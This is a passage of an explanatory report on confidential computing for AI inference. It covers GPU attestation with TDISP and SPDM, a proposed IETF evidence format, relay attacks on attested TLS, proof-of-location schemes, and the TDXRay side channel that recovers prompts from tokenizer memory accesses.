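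| What the user wants to know | Where the evidence comes from | After theft of the processor's key |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine and runs known firmware | The GPU's signature | Still reliable |
| The VM runs the expected software | The processor's report | Attacker can forge it |
| The GPU's interface is locked with safe settings | Interface report, passed on by the VM | Attacker can invent it |
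| This GPU is attached to this VM | The TSM and the VM | Attacker can invent it |

The interface report is hard for anyone outside the SPDM session to verify because the GPU doesn't sign it. The GPU sends it through the session, where a MAC protects it. Checking the MAC requires the session's keys, and anyone who holds those keys could have created the message.

TDISP wouldn't have stopped the TEE.fail demonstration. A GPU could make such an attack harder by authenticating the host's TSM and including the TSM's identity in its signed evidence. However, SPDM makes mutual authentication optional, and the standard evidence has no field for that identity. This method would also fail if the attacker had stolen the TSM's key along with the processor's.

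### A standard format for device evidence

A remote verifier needs the GPU's evidence in a format it can read, regardless of who made the GPU or the processor. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes such a format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The June 2026 draft expires on 25 December 2026 unless it is renewed.

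The proposed Device Assignment Token holds a nonce and an entry for each device attached to the VM. For a device that supports SPDM, the entry contains measurements, certificates or both. It may also contain:

- the device's signature over its measurements, with the messages needed to verify it
- the device's answer to an SPDM challenge
- the TDISP interface report
- the opening messages in which the two sides agreed on versions and algorithms

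A program inside the VM, called the lead attester, assembles the evidence. It receives a nonce from the verifier, passes it to the processor and every device, and collects their replies. It then signs the whole package with its own key.

This package is more useful than separate documents because the VM's software declares which devices belong to it. If a verifier has confirmed the VM's measurement and checked that the signing key belongs to that VM, it has reason to believe the declaration. The verifier can also check the interface settings itself instead of relying on the VM to do so.

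The format doesn't solve the problem of a false VM, and Poirier and colleagues don't claim that it does. An attacker who can forge the processor's evidence can also supply a lead attester that packages a distant GPU's measurements with an invented interface report. The format repackages what SPDM provides, and Poirier and colleagues leave further security requirements to others. They also warn that an attacker could exploit faulty hardware or a poor implementation of TDISP.

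Most of the fields are optional, so a verifier has to decide which ones it requires. The draft even allows an entry for older PCIe devices without SPDM. This entry contains little more than vendor and device numbers, which are easy to copy, so a verifier shouldn't release a secret on the basis of it.

The tokens also raise a privacy problem because they can reveal what kind of computation a VM is doing and can let someone who collects them follow a workload as it moves between servers. The draft doesn't cover accelerators on the same chip as the processor, or VMs that migrate between servers.

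### Where the user's connection ends

The user's prompt reaches the server over a network connection, normally protected by TLS. In attested TLS, the server sends attestation evidence while setting up the connection. The evidence is cryptographically linked to the connection, for example by including a hash of the server's TLS key. The user's software then encrypts the prompt for whoever holds that key.

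SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to a connection. None prevented relay attacks, in which a user verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. Affected products include Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and one vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

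The evidence identifies the software but not the particular server running it. A large AI service may run the same software on thousands of machines, all of which produce equally acceptable evidence. An attacker who compromises one of them can use it to receive connections meant for the others without the users noticing.

This makes physical attacks more dangerous than they first appear, because one compromised machine could be enough. An attacker doesn't need an interposer in every server of a well-guarded datacentre, and if a service accepts any machine with valid evidence, the compromised one could be anywhere in the world.

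TDISP and IDE do not address this problem because they protect the prompt only after it reaches the VM. The IETF's SEAT working group is developing standards for attested connections and using formal verification to check them. Better protocols may close some of the gaps, but the user will still have to decide which machines to accept.

### Proving where a machine is

Users can respond to both relay attacks and interposers by demanding evidence of a server's location. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions of this that blockchain projects have begun to adopt. Users can require proof that a machine is in a known cloud datacentre, or accept only specific processors they know to be in secure places.

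Rezabek and colleagues designed a system of the first kind, Data Center Execution Assurance, which produces a "proof of cloud". It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a computer loaded at start-up and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so its signature shows that the machine belongs to that provider.

A TPM's signature next to a processor's report would prove little, because an attacker could combine a TPM from a datacentre with a processor at home, much as TEE.fail combined a false VM with someone else's GPU. The system therefore checks that the TPM and TDX evidence contain matching measurements of the VM's firmware, kernel and other software. The researchers proved in a formal model that this prevents the mixing of evidence from different machines, even if the host's software is malicious. They also built a working version on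 Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX.

It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures a VM's software at launch but lacks the registers that TDX uses for later measurements.

Proof of location shifts the tenant's trust to the provider, which must certify only TPMs in machines it protects and keep interposers away from those machines. A rogue technician inside the datacentre could still install an interposer. Proof of location therefore helps greatly if the tenant worries mainly about anonymous operators, but very little if the tenant worries about the provider's own staff.

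Location also has little effect on software attacks such as Staleus, which an operator can carry out even in the most secure building. Rezabek and colleagues offer a partial remedy for customers who rent a whole physical server, in which the TPM's evidence also covers the hypervisor, so a user can reject a server whose hypervisor has been altered.

### What memory access patterns reveal

Even if all four claims are true, the operator may be able to learn much of a user's prompt, because memory encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts of it a program uses.

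*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) demonstrated this on language models running in TDX. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer, which usually runs on the CPU, splits the text into short pieces and looks them up in a table. The table entries it reads depend on the prompt, so someone who can see the order of those reads can recover the text.

The attacker must control the hypervisor but doesn't need physical access or the VM's cooperation. TDX prevents the hypervisor from reading the VM's memory. But the hypervisor can temporarily block access to pages to detect when the VM tries to use them, and it can measure whether a piece of data is in the processor's shared cache. The researchers reconstructed prompts from a single recording, and the results were on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

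The experiments covered three generations of Xeon processors, including the recent Xeon 6. Each ran at a fixed processor speed with one virtual processor per VM, which reduces noise. Results might be less accurate on a busy commercial server, but a malicious operator can choose how busy a server is.

The leak occurs before the prompt reaches the GPU, so locking the interface and encrypting the link do not prevent it. On PCIe, IDE also leaves the timing and size of transfers visible, which gives the operator a second way to learn about the same workload.

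The processor makers exclude most leaks of this kind from their threat models and expect software developers to prevent them. Google's review of TDX also left them out. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) states that the research reveals no new vulnerability in AMD's products, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. This is standard practice for encryption software, but most AI software wasn't written that way.

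Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and found the loss of speed acceptable. A service could adopt it without waiting for new processors. The processor's evidence includes a measurement of the VM's software, so users could confirm that the service had adopted the tokenizer if the operator published that software for others to inspect and reproduce the measurement.
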